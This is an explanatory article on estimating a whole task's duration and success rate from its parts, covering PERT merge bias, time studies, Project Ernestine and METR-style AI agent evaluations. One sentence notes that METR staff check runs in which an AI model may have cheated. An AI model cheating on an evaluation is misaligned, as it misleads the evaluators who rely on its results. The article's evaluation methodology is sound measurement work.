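# Estimating the duration or reliability of a whole task from measured parts

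## What is measured and what is inferred

People often cannot observe a whole task enough times to learn directly how long it takes or how often it succeeds, so they measure its parts and calculate the figure for the whole. Industrial engineers set the time for a factory job by adding the times of its separate motions. Reliability engineers calculate the reliability of a machine from tests of its components. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) use both calculations. All of them measure only the parts and infer the figure for the whole, which therefore depends on assumptions about how the parts fit together as well as on the accuracy of the measurements.

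### Why people measure parts

Measuring complete runs can take too long. If a task takes a specialist a month, each attempt yields one observation for a month of work.

Shorter tasks can still take a lot of time and work to run in full. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each model six times on every task in its collection, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory these should finish in about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check runs in which the model may have cheated.

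Complete success can also be so rare that full runs provide almost no information. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested eight AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps) on very long, repetitive computer tasks. Human testers completed 82.62% of the tasks, so the tasks were feasible. The best agent completed 11.53%, and every other agent completed less than 3%. Five of the eight completed none, and a score of zero doesn't show whether an agent nearly finished or failed at once.

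Testers divide a task that an agent rarely completes into stages because full runs produce too few successes to measure easily. Suppose that a task has three stages and that an agent passes each stage one time in ten, regardless of what happened before. It completes the whole task once in 1,000 runs on average, and a tester who does 1,000 full runs still has about a 37% chance of seeing no success. Ten trials of each stage, 30 short trials in total, produce one success per stage on average. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities that work this way. The evaluator divides the dangerous task into ordered milestones, builds a starting point at which the earlier milestones are already complete, and runs the agent a few times from there.

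The tasks of most interest for AI agents are now too long for evaluators to time or run often. Evaluators commonly express an agent's ability as a time horizon, the human task length at which the agent's fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 96 tasks from METR's enlarged collection that people had attempted while being timed, and none has a measured length above 18.5 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their lengths are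 estimates. As AI agents advance, evaluators rely more on calculation from shorter pieces or on expert judgement.

### Terms

A **segment** is a part of a task that has a defined start and end and can be timed or scored separately. The **whole task** is everything from the real start of the work to its real finish.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could work on them in parallel. Estimating a whole task from its parts is both useful and risky when, as in debugging, the later parts need the results of the earlier ones.

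**End-to-end measurement** means timing or scoring the whole task, from its real start to its real finish. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording whether an AI agent reached the correct final state, how much wall-clock time passed, and how many actions it took.

A segment's **stand-alone success rate** is how often it succeeds when tested separately. Its **conditional success rate** is how often it succeeds in runs where all earlier segments succeeded. A technician who practises only the fourth step of a job, from a starting point a colleague has set up correctly, obtains a stand-alone rate. To obtain the conditional rate, the technician would have to begin at the first step each time and count only the runs in which the first three steps succeeded.

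A step's success rate within a full run can be higher or lower than its rate in a separate test. A run that has reached the fourth step may carry small errors from the first three, which lower its chance of success. It may also be one of the easier cases, because the difficult ones have already failed, which makes success more likely than in a separate test on mixed cases.

### An invented example: restoring a database

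Suppose a company loses its customer database when a disk fails and must restore it from a backup. The operations team has divided the restoration into five steps, and has tried and timed each one separately. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Minutes | Success rate | Minutes so far | Success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the latest backup and check it | 5 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.98 |
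| 2. Prepare a new server | 10 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 3. Copy the backup to the server | 30 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.84 |
| 4. Reapply the changes made since the backup | 15 | 0.92 | 60 | 0.77 |
| 5. Check the data and reconnect the website | 10 | 0.97 | 70 | 0.75 |

Each step begins when the previous one ends, so the restoration takes 5 + 10 + 30 + 15 + 10 = 70 minutes if every step works the first time. It takes longer if the copy fails and the team repeats it, and less time if two people can do two steps at once.

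When every step must succeed and each step's success rate is conditional on the earlier successes, the rates multiply to give the success rate of the whole task. Here that is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.75. Of 1,000 restorations, 980 get past the first step, 931 the second, 838 the third, 771 the fourth and 748 the fifth. The second rate, 0.95, has to describe the 980 restorations that got past the first step, and a rate for server preparation in general may not hold for them.

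The team in the example has only stand-alone rates. Its figure of 0.75 is a **product estimate**, the whole-task success rate calculated by multiplying the segments' stand-alone rates. Reliability engineers have long used this calculation for equipment that fails when any one component fails. The estimate is guaranteed to be correct only if each stand-alone rate equals the conditional rate it replaces.

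The average share of steps completed differs from the share of runs that succeed, although people sometimes report it as a success rate. In the example, if a restoration stops at its first failure, the average run completes about 85% of the steps, but only 75% of runs restore the database. The difference can be far larger. *HeLM* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects in tasks where earlier events matter, defines success as the percentage of subtasks a robot completes. It separately records whether the robot followed the required order and whether it stopped when the task was done. Under a strict score for the whole task, the comparison systems fell to near zero on most tasks. They had completed subtasks, but in the wrong order or without stopping properly, and the percentage of subtasks does not reflect either fault.

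### Four questions to ask of an estimate

Anyone who receives a figure such as 70 minutes or 0.75 should ask:

1. Does the estimate include every segment?
2. Did the measurement of each segment take place under the conditions of the real run?
3. Do the segments affect one another?
4. How many trials lie behind each figure?

Omitted segments make the calculated time too short and the calculated success rate too high. Suppose that in the database example, nobody listed a 20-minute wait for a manager to approve the restoration. The true duration is then 90 minutes, and if one approval request in ten goes unanswered, the true success rate is 0.67 rather than 0.75. Forgotten segments are often ones that no instruction mentions. *OS-Marathon* names three abilities that its tasks require: planning, repeating steps consistently, and performing closing actions that are only implicit in the task. Failure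 in any one of them is enough to spoil the whole run, and a tester who took the list of segments from the written instructions could easily miss the closing actions.

Conditions matter even when the list is complete. The team may have timed the 30-minute copy on a quiet night with a small test database, which makes it a poor guide to copying a full database on a busy afternoon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, have this defect on a large scale. He estimates that AI models reach 80% success on real tasks of around nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself and the benchmark estimates come from a general index of AI capability, not from direct tests. Part of the gap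 also arises because an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times define the benchmark. The comparison is good evidence that a change of conditions can greatly alter the result, but weaker evidence of the exact amount.

Tests from a prepared starting point raise the same difficulty. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate upper limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task. These limits hold for a real deployment only if the agent is no more likely to reach any milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run. They call this the transport assumption and note that the testing does not check it.

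The results of different segments can be correlated because they share a cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple case with two milestones and one hidden factor. The factor is present with probability *r*, and every attempt at either milestone succeeds if it is present and fails if it is absent. Tested separately, each milestone has a success rate of *r*, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate of *r*² for passing both. The true chance is *r*, because an agent that passes one milestone will certainly pass the other. With *r* = 0.9, the estimate is 0.81 instead of 0.90, a modest error. With *r* = 0.01, the estimate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, which would seriously understate the risk if the task measured a dangerous capability.

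The product estimate can also be too high. A copy of the database may contain a few damaged records that nobody notices, so step 3 counts as a success but step 4 fails. The team tried step 4 on a clean copy, so it never saw this problem. Durations can also depend on one another, for example when a hurried check at step 1 saves two minutes but adds an hour later.

A figure based on few trials is unreliable, even if the answers to the other three questions are satisfactory. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an agent's true probability of success on a task from its observed pass rate, which is successes divided by attempts. Repeating the attempts can change the observed rate but not the true probability, so two tasks with the same true probability can show different pass rates. A pass rate reported without the number of attempts gives no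 indication of its precision. If the true rate of step 2 is 0.95 and the team tries it 20 times, there is about a 36% chance that every trial succeeds and the team records 1.00. With the six runs per task that METR uses, an agent that truly succeeds nine times in ten has a 53% chance of a perfect record on that task. METR can tolerate this because it fits one curve to the results of more than a hundred tasks, but a team that multiplies five separate rates does not pool its results in this way.

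Reliably measuring how long a task takes also requires repeated trials. ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's analysis treats the average human time for each task as exactly known, although some averages come from few attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around the time horizons by 14%.

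## Adding segment times

The 70 minutes in the database example is the sum of five step times. This sum is the average duration of a restoration if each time is an average, the steps follow one another, and each average describes the step as it occurs in a real run. If the times are medians, or if two steps run at once, the sum can be badly wrong even though every time is correct.

### Consecutive segments

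For segments that follow one another, the expected time of the whole (its long-run average) equals the sum of the expected times of the segments:

E[T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ] = E[T₁] + E[T₂] + … + E[Tₙ]

The average total duration equals the sum of the steps' average durations even when those durations depend on one another, although dependence affects how much the total varies. Suppose two steps each take 5 minutes when the network is fast and 15 minutes when it is slow, and the network is fast half the time. If both steps use the same network, the total is either 10 or 30 minutes, with an average of 20. If they use separate networks, the total can also be 20 minutes, but the average is still 20.

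The equation requires each segment's average time in real runs. If the team timed the later steps only after careful checks at step 1, but hurries some of those checks in real runs, its averages for the later steps will be wrong, and so will the total.

Medians do not generally add in this way, because task times are usually skewed. A step cannot take less than zero time, but one unexpected problem can make it take several times longer than usual. Statisticians often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose five segments each have a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. The medians add up to 50 minutes, but the mean of each segment is 10 × e^0.5, or about 16.5 minutes, so the expected total is about 82 minutes. The most likely time for each segment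 is only about 3.7 minutes, and five of those add up to about 18. A manager who asks five technicians how long their step "usually" takes could receive either medians or most likely times.

If the segments are independent, the median for the whole task is roughly 70 minutes rather than 50, and only about a quarter of runs finish within 50 minutes. Each segment has about one chance in six of taking more than 27 minutes, so 58% of runs contain at least one segment that slow. If the segments were perfectly correlated, so that a run was equally fast or slow throughout, the median total would be exactly 50 minutes, while the mean would still be 82. Estimating the median total, unlike the mean, therefore requires knowing how the segment times vary together.

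The same knowledge is necessary for the spread of the total. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

Var(T₁ + … + Tₙ) = the sum of the variances + 2 × the sum of the covariances of all pairs

The covariance of two segments is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose five segments each have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If they are independent, the covariances are zero, the variance of the total is 5 × 25 = 125, and its standard deviation is 11.2 minutes. If they are perfectly correlated, each of the ten pairs adds 2 × 25 to the variance, which rises to 625, and the standard deviation is 25 minutes. A correlation of only 0.2 between every pair gives a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a third more than under independence. Separate trials of each segment cannot be used to estimate these correlations, because no trial contains two segments of the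 same run.

### Parallel segments and the critical path

If two people do two steps at once, the work that depends on both must wait for the slower one. In the database example, one technician could find the backup (5 minutes) while another prepares the server (10 minutes). The copy could then begin after 10 minutes instead of 15, and the restoration would take 65 minutes. A path is a chain of segments that must follow one another, and the whole task takes as long as its longest path, called the critical path. The other paths have **slack**, which is how long they can be delayed without delaying the finish.

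When segments run in parallel, the average time to finish all of them can be longer than the longest of their individual averages. Suppose two independent segments start together, and each has an exponentially distributed duration averaging 10 minutes. The first to finish takes 5 minutes on average, because either one can be first. The other then takes another 10 minutes on average, because with exponential times the chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long the segment has already run. Both are therefore complete after 15 minutes on average. With five such segments, the average is 22.8 minutes.

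When two segments run in parallel, dependence between their times affects even the average finish time. If the two segments always took equally long, both would be complete after 10 minutes on average. Independent delays make the average finish later, because a delay in either segment is enough to hold up the whole task.

### PERT and paths that merge

Project planners face this problem on a large scale. PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which the US Navy introduced in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile programme, asks for three estimates of each activity's duration: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. It converts them as follows:

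- mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
- standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

If the copy in the database example could take 20 minutes at best, 30 most likely and 70 at worst, its PERT mean is 35 minutes and its standard deviation is 8.3 minutes. The mean corrects for skew, so the planner adds means instead of most-likely values. The formula is an approximation that assumes the times follow a beta distribution, and its inputs are people's forecasts, which contain errors. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) examined both the assumed distribution and the shortcut formulas as sources of error in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*.

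PERT then treats the path with the largest total mean as the critical path. It adds the means and the variances along that path, and calculates the chance of meeting a deadline from a normal distribution with the summed mean and variance. Adding the variances is valid only if the durations are independent, an assumption that *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* states. A more serious problem is that the calculation ignores every other path, though any of them may turn out to be the longest.

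Suppose a project needs two independent chains of work to finish, each averaging 50 days with a standard deviation of 11.2 days. Both durations follow a bell curve. The later of the two to finish takes 56.3 days on average, and there is a 25% chance that both finish within 50 days. PERT uses only one chain, so it gives an expected duration of 50 days and a 50% chance of finishing by then. Planners call this error **merge bias** because it arises where paths meet. Analysis by MacCrimmon and Ryavec helped establish that it makes the estimated duration too short. The error grows with the number of paths. If ten independent paths each have a 90% chance of being on time, the project has a 35% chance.

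The bias is small when one path is much longer than the rest. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) describes a real project in which several parallel paths instead had similar means and large variances. The PERT calculation gave the manager a very good chance of finishing on time, when the real chance was very poor. According to ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, the developers of PERT and of the related critical path method knew about merge bias and wrote about it. It has nevertheless persisted in teaching. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* (2005) used simulation to check simple examples from two well-regarded textbooks and found errors large enough to cast doubt on whether PERT's duration estimates are useful at all.

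Simulation avoids the single-path error. A computer draws a random duration for every activity, finds the longest path for that draw, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give the whole distribution of finishing times, including runs in which a path that usually has slack becomes critical. The planner still has to supply a distribution for each activity's duration and any correlations between durations.

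### Standard times

Factories have long needed times for short jobs that workers repeat all day. In a time study, an analyst divides the job into elements. *Work measurement Time study* (Saxena, 2021) defines an element as a distinct part of the job, made up of one or more basic motions and chosen because it is convenient to observe and time. The analyst times each element with a stopwatch over several cycles, averages the results, and then makes two corrections to turn the observed time into a standard time.

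The first correction is the performance rating. While timing, the analyst judges the worker's pace against a "normal" pace, which counts as 100. The normal time is observed time × rating / 100, which raises a fast worker's time and lowers a slow worker's. The second correction is the allowance, a percentage added for fatigue, personal needs and interruptions.

Here is an invented example, the packing of a box of jars:

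| Element | Observed minutes | Rating | Normal minutes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the carton | 0.20 | 110 | 0.22 |
| Pack the jars | 0.50 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Seal and label | 0.30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Fetch more cartons (once every ten boxes) | 2.00 | 100 | 0.20 |

The normal times add up to 1.17 minutes, with the last element counted at a tenth of its length because it occurs in one cycle out of ten. With an allowance of 15%, the standard time is 1.17 × 1.15, or about 1.35 minutes per box.

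A standard time describes a job under stated conditions, which King Saud University's *Introduction to Work Measurement* lists as an average worker, a standard pace, a standard method, and a work unit with a defined state before and after processing. The analyst's rating of the worker's pace is the least reliable part of the calculation because it depends on one observer's idea of a normal pace. Random timing errors partly cancel when the analyst adds many elements, but a mistaken idea of normal pace shifts every element in the same direction. If the analyst rates everyone 10% too high, the time for the whole job comes out 10% too long.

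Predetermined motion-time systems, such as Methods-Time Measurement and Work-Factor, let an analyst estimate how long a job takes without a stopwatch. Their developers timed basic motions such as reaching, grasping, moving and positioning, and published the results in tables. The analyst lists each motion the job requires, with details such as the distance of a reach, looks up the times and adds them. The times in the tables are already set for a normal pace, so the analyst doesn't have to rate a worker's pace and can estimate a job that no one has done yet. The analyst does have to assume that a motion takes about the same time whatever comes before or after it, and that the list of motions is complete.

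### The Keystroke-Level Model

*The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) applied the same idea to computer use. Its model predicts how long an expert takes to do a routine task without errors. The designer lists the elementary actions, called operators, and adds their standard times. A designer can therefore compare two interfaces before either is built.

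Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives a slightly extended set of operators with these recommended times:

| Operator | Action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key (average non-secretarial typist) | 0.28 |
| P | Point at a target with the mouse | 1.1 |
| B | Press or release the mouse button | 0.1 |
| H | Move the hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
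| M | Pause for a routine mental act | 1.2 |
| W | Wait for the computer | depends on the system |

Kieras's worked example is deleting a file on an early Macintosh by dragging its icon to the trash can. The user points to the icon, presses the button, drags the icon to the trash can, releases the button, and points back to the original window. These three P operators and two B operators take 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.5 seconds. An experienced user also pauses twice, once to decide on the deletion and once to find the file, which brings the predicted time to 5.9 seconds. He then tests a proposed improvement, a Delete command in a menu. Its physical actions take 4.8 seconds, 1.3 seconds longer than dragging, because the user has to point at one more target. The menu is faster only when a window hides the trash can, which raises the dragging time to 6.3 seconds.

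Kieras calls choosing the number and position of mental pauses the hardest part of the method. A new user who checks every step pauses seven times in the same deletion, which brings the total to 11.9 seconds using Kieras's operator times (he prints 12.6). Practised users look for an icon while already moving their hand towards it, so the designer has to leave out a pause. The designer's judgement about what a user thinks can therefore change the estimate more than any error in the table of times.

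Card and colleagues tested the model on ten systems and found a prediction error of 21% for individual tasks. That is accurate enough to distinguish designs that differ greatly, but a prediction for one task cannot distinguish two designs that differ by a few per cent. Adding segment times fails when people do several things at once for most of the task, as telephone operators do.

### Project Ernestine

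In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the telephone company NYNEX was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when a caller dialled 0. The new workstation displayed a full screen of information faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most calls. Each second saved on the average call was worth about $3 million a year. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) compared the old and new workstations separately with a model and a field trial during the same period.

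Adding the times of single actions was inadequate even for the old workstation. Gray and colleagues videotaped a call in which a customer asked to charge a call to a calling card, and added the times of the operator's actions and the system's delays. The sum was 17.85 seconds, but the call took 13. The customer spoke for 6.28 seconds and the operator spent 4.47 seconds keying in the card number, much of it while the customer was still reading the number out, so the sum counted the overlapping seconds twice.

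The researchers therefore used a critical-path model. They divided each call into very small actions, such as hearing a phrase, moving the eyes, deciding, pressing a key, and waiting for the system. They took the durations of visible actions from videotapes of experienced operators, and those of invisible ones from published psychology research, such as 50 milliseconds for a simple mental step. A person can speak while pressing a key but cannot press two keys at once with the same finger, so actions of the same kind had to follow one another, while actions of different kinds could overlap. The researchers drew lines between actions to show which ones needed information from others. They then used project-management software to find the path with the longest total duration.

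They modelled one typical call in each of 15 categories on both workstations. They modelled the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone operate it. After weighting the categories by how often each occurred, they predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call.

In the field trial, 24 operators used the new workstation for four months while 24 others, matched on speed and work schedule, used the old one. The analysis covered 72,390 real calls from both groups. Gray and colleagues left out the first month when comparing the trial with the model, because the operators were still learning and the model describes experts. Over the other three months, the new workstation was 0.65 seconds slower per call, or 3.4%. That difference would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year, and the company decided not to buy the new workstation.

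Everyone had expected calls to become shorter. Gray, John and Atwood (1992), in *The Precis of Project Ernestine*, report that the manufacturer had forecast a saving of 2 seconds per call. The 1993 paper reconstructs the reasoning behind such forecasts by subtracting 0.28 seconds for each keystroke removed and 0.88 seconds for the faster screen. It reports an average saving of 5.2%, or 18.6% (4.1 seconds) after weighting by call frequency. The second figure cannot be right, because the calculation removes at most four keystrokes from any call and so can save no more than 2 seconds. Both figures are savings, but calls actually took longer.

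Comparing single steps gave the wrong result because most of the improved steps had slack. On the old workstation, conversation made up 64% of the critical path on average and keying only 6%. In one calling-card call, the new procedure removed two keystrokes near the beginning, but this saved no time because the operator had been making them while greeting and listening to the customer. The procedure also added one keystroke near the end, when nothing else was happening, so the call took longer even though it had one fewer keystroke overall.

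The faster screen had a similar flaw. The new workstation completed the full screen sooner but displayed the first line 0.57 seconds later, and an operator needed only that line to choose a greeting. This delay was on the critical path of every call. The new keyboard also lengthened some calls because it grouped the keys, including the one that ended a call, closely under the right hand. On the old keyboard, the operator's left hand moved to that key while the right hand was still busy.

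The agreement between 0.63 and 0.65 seconds is closer than the method can generally achieve. On each workstation, eight of the model's 15 predictions for individual categories missed the observed time by more than 20%. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled in the average. The new workstation's measured disadvantage also varied, from 2.4% to 5.2% over the three months of the trial. Better evidence for the model is that it correctly predicted which workstation would be faster in 12 of the 15 categories and identified the delays responsible.

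The comparison was also more accurate because the model made similar errors for both workstations. Its predicted call times were a little over 4% too short for each, and this error almost vanished when the researchers subtracted one prediction from the other. The error would have remained in an estimate of how long a call takes. The predictions were 0.6 seconds too short on average even for the videotaped calls that supplied the model's timings, which Gray and colleagues took as a sign that the model consistently left something out.

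## Segments that are left out or wrongly measured

Project Ernestine's model probably left something out. Any estimate built from parts can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because someone may have forgotten a segment, timed one between the wrong points, tested one under easier conditions than the real ones, or discarded awkward runs. Most of these errors make the whole task look faster and more reliable than it is, but a few have the opposite effect.

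| Error | Estimated time | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a necessary segment | Too short | Too high |
| Leaving out repeat attempts after a failure | Too short | Too low |
| Leaving a gap between two segments | Too short | Too high |
| Counting the same work in two segments | Too long | Too low |
| Testing practised workers or clean inputs | Too short | Too high |
| Watching the worker | Usually too short | Usually too high |
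| Timing only successful runs | Usually too short | No effect |
| Dropping runs that hit a time limit | Too short | Usually too high |

### Omitted segments and coverage

People tend to forget the segments between the visible steps, such as setting up, handing work over, waiting and checking. In the database example, leaving out one such segment, the manager's approval, lowered the estimated time from 90 minutes to 70 and raised the estimated success rate from 0.67 to 0.75.

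**Coverage** is the share of the whole task's time or failure chance that the measured segments account for. Here the five steps account for 70 of the 90 minutes, or 78% of the time, and 25 of the 33 percentage points of failure, or 77%. The two shares are close here, but they can differ widely. If the forgotten segment were a password prompt that took ten seconds and failed one time in ten, the measured steps would cover more than 99% of the time but still only 77% of the failures. A team that looked for omissions only by checking for unaccounted time would miss the prompt.

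Leaving out a necessary segment makes the time estimate too short whenever the segment is on the critical path, and has no effect if the segment fits entirely into another path's waiting time. It can't make the estimate too long, because no segment takes less than zero time. Leaving out a segment also makes the estimated success rate too high, unless that segment never fails. A run succeeds only if the omitted segment and all the measured ones succeed, and these runs are a subset of the runs in which the measured segments succeed. This remains true when the segments affect one another. Other errors may happen to cancel the effect of an omission.

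Small omissions add up. Ten forgotten actions that each take two minutes and succeed 99% of the time add 20 minutes to the task and multiply its success rate by 0.90, about the same effect as the manager's approval.

Repeat attempts are different because a run can succeed without them. Suppose the team retries a failed 30-minute copy once, and the second attempt also has a success rate of 0.90. The average time for the step rises from 30 to 33 minutes, and its success rate rises from 0.90 to 0.99. An estimate that leaves out the second attempt understates both the duration of the whole restoration and its success rate, which it puts at 0.75 instead of 0.82.

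### Boundaries between segments

A complete list of segments can still have gaps between them. Suppose the timer for preparing the server stops when the server starts up, and the timer for the copy starts when data begins to move. In between, a technician spends four minutes entering passwords and connecting the two machines. Neither timer is running, so the estimate omits those four minutes. If the connection fails, the failure isn't counted against either step.

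The reverse error is counting a segment twice. If both timers run while the technician connects the machines, the estimate includes those four minutes twice. If the connection fails one time in twenty and the trials of both steps include it, the product of the two success rates includes the factor 0.95 twice. The overlapping actions in Project Ernestine's calling-card call produced a larger error of the same kind.

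The team can avoid both errors by choosing one visible event to mark the end of each segment and the start of the next. It can also check the boundaries by timing one complete restoration from start to finish. When the steps follow one another, any difference between this total and the sum of the segment times from the same run comes from gaps or double counting, since the workers and conditions are the same.

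### Conditions during the measurement

A technician who prepares a server 20 times in one morning gets faster and stops making the early mistakes. But the company may lose its database only once in two years, and whoever is on duty may never have prepared a replacement server. The average of the 20 trials then underestimates the time and overestimates the success rate, and the first trial may be a better guide. Clean inputs have the same effect, because the tester has already dealt with the damaged files and missing passwords that slow down a real run.

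Testing a segment separately can also make it look slower than it is. A technician who starts at step 4 has to spend time finding out what the earlier steps did, which a technician doing the whole task would already know.

People usually work faster or more carefully when they are observed, but a worker who expects the measured time to become a quota has a reason to slow down. The performance rating in a factory time study is meant to correct for both effects.

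### Runs missing from the data

Timing only successful runs gives the average duration of a success, but a planner often needs the average duration of an attempt. Suppose six technicians out of ten find a fault in 20 minutes each, and the other four give up after 90. The successful attempts average 20 minutes, but a manager should expect a technician assigned to such a fault to be busy for 48. Leaving out failures usually makes the estimate too low, because difficult cases take longer and fail more often. The estimate is too high when failures happen early, as when a wrong password locks the account in the first minute. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes a person, so this choice also affects the task lengths used to calculate time horizons.

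If a run is stopped at a 60-minute time limit, its full duration is known only to be more than 60 minutes. Dropping such a **censored run** removes one of the slowest runs from the data.

Suppose that ten technicians each look for the cause of a server fault. Five of them work in a room that is free for 60 minutes, and five in a room that is free for 120. These are the invented results, with a plus sign after each censored run:

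| Limit | Minutes taken |
|---|---|
| 60 | 40, 55, 60+, 60+, 60+ |
| 120 | 50, 65, 80, 100, 120+ |

The six finished runs average 65 minutes, with a median of 60. Counting the four stopped runs as if they had finished at their time limits raises the average to 69 minutes, which is still too low because each of those runs would have taken longer than its limit.

A survival estimate uses each censored run for as long as it lasted. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, starts with the share of unfinished runs at 100%. Each time a run finishes, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of runs in progress that continued past that point.

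| Minute | Runs in progress | Runs that finish | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 55 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 65 | 4 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 80 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.175 |

The number in progress falls from eight to four because one run finishes at 55 minutes and three reach their limit at 60. At 65 minutes, three of the remaining four continue, so the estimated share still unfinished becomes 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525. This share first falls below one half at 80 minutes, so the estimated median is 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than the median of the finished runs.

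The mean is harder to estimate because nobody knows how long the slowest runs would have taken. If every run still unfinished at 120 minutes had ended then, the survival estimate of the mean would be about 78 minutes, so the real mean is probably higher. An analyst can get a figure by assuming that an unfinished run always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute. The mean is then the total time observed divided by the number of finishes, 690 / 6 = 115 minutes. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about the slow runs.

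Dropping the censored runs also distorts the success rate. All six remaining runs succeeded, so the rate appears to be 100%. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives 60%, but that figure combines runs with two different time limits. The survival estimate gives a success rate of 30% within 60 minutes and about 82% within 120 minutes.

The survival estimate is valid only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its progress. This condition is met when a run stops because the room booking ends, but not when a supervisor stops technicians who look lost, because their runs would have taken longer than the others still in progress at the same minute. The method also can't distinguish a slow technician from one who would never have found the fault.

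### Durations that people guess

Often nobody has timed the segments, and the figures come from people's judgement. When people judge a whole task at once, they usually expect it to take less time than it does, an error psychologists call the **planning fallacy**. According to *Backward planning*, people make this error even though they realise that similar tasks have taken longer in the past. In a 1994 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Even if everything went as badly as possible, they expected to take only 48.6 days on average.

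According to Moher in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, one reason people underestimate how long a task will take is that they have an incomplete idea of the necessary steps. If that is right, listing the steps before estimating the whole, which psychologists call **unpacking**, should help. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy gifts for. The people who made a list gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't normally divide a task finely enough on their own, and that listing the parts brings neglected ones to mind.

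Later experiments found that the effect depends on which parts people think about. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. One group's question mentioned no parts of the job, and its estimates averaged 8.5 minutes. The average was 6.2 minutes in a second group, whose question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which are quick, and 12.7 minutes in a third, whose question mentioned inserting special phonetic characters, which is slow. The drop from 8.5 to 6.2 minutes was statistically significant, as was the difference between 6.2 and 12.7, but the increase from 8.5 to 12.7 was not clearly established.

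The position of a part in the sequence also affected estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 101 students how long it would take to get ready for a date after jogging. Students whose question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes estimated 74 minutes on average, against 49 for those whose question mentioned putting on their chosen clothes. Both actions are short. When the students later listed the activities involved, the two groups listed about the same number, but the first group allowed more time for each. In a follow-up with 67 people, those reminded of the early action reported picturing the preparations in more detail. In another experiment, with 125 students, reminders of parts that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference.

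None of these participants did the task, so the experiments cannot show which estimate was most accurate. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a more detailed question always produces a longer and better estimate. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance events, not from missing knowledge.

### When separate estimates help

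People can estimate each part of a task and add the results, instead of listing the parts and then judging the whole. Forsyth and Burt (2008) compared the two approaches in three experiments. Some participants allotted time to a single task, and others allotted time to each of its subtasks. The subtask times added up to significantly more than the single-task time in all three experiments. Forsyth and Burt called this the segmentation effect.

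The longer total is an improvement only if the original estimate was too short. Forsyth and Burt found that adding separate estimates reduced the error for tasks that people were likely to underestimate, but produced overestimates for tasks that they would otherwise have judged about right (described in Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019, *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*). Separate estimates are therefore most useful for long, unfamiliar jobs with many steps that are easy to forget. They can make the estimate worse for a short routine job whose total time people already know from experience.

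Estimates for the parts of a task can add up to more than an estimate for the whole, partly because people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Dividing a long task into short pieces replaces one guess that is probably too low with many that are probably too high. The total can therefore rise even if nobody remembers an extra step, so a longer total is not in itself evidence that the list of steps is more complete.

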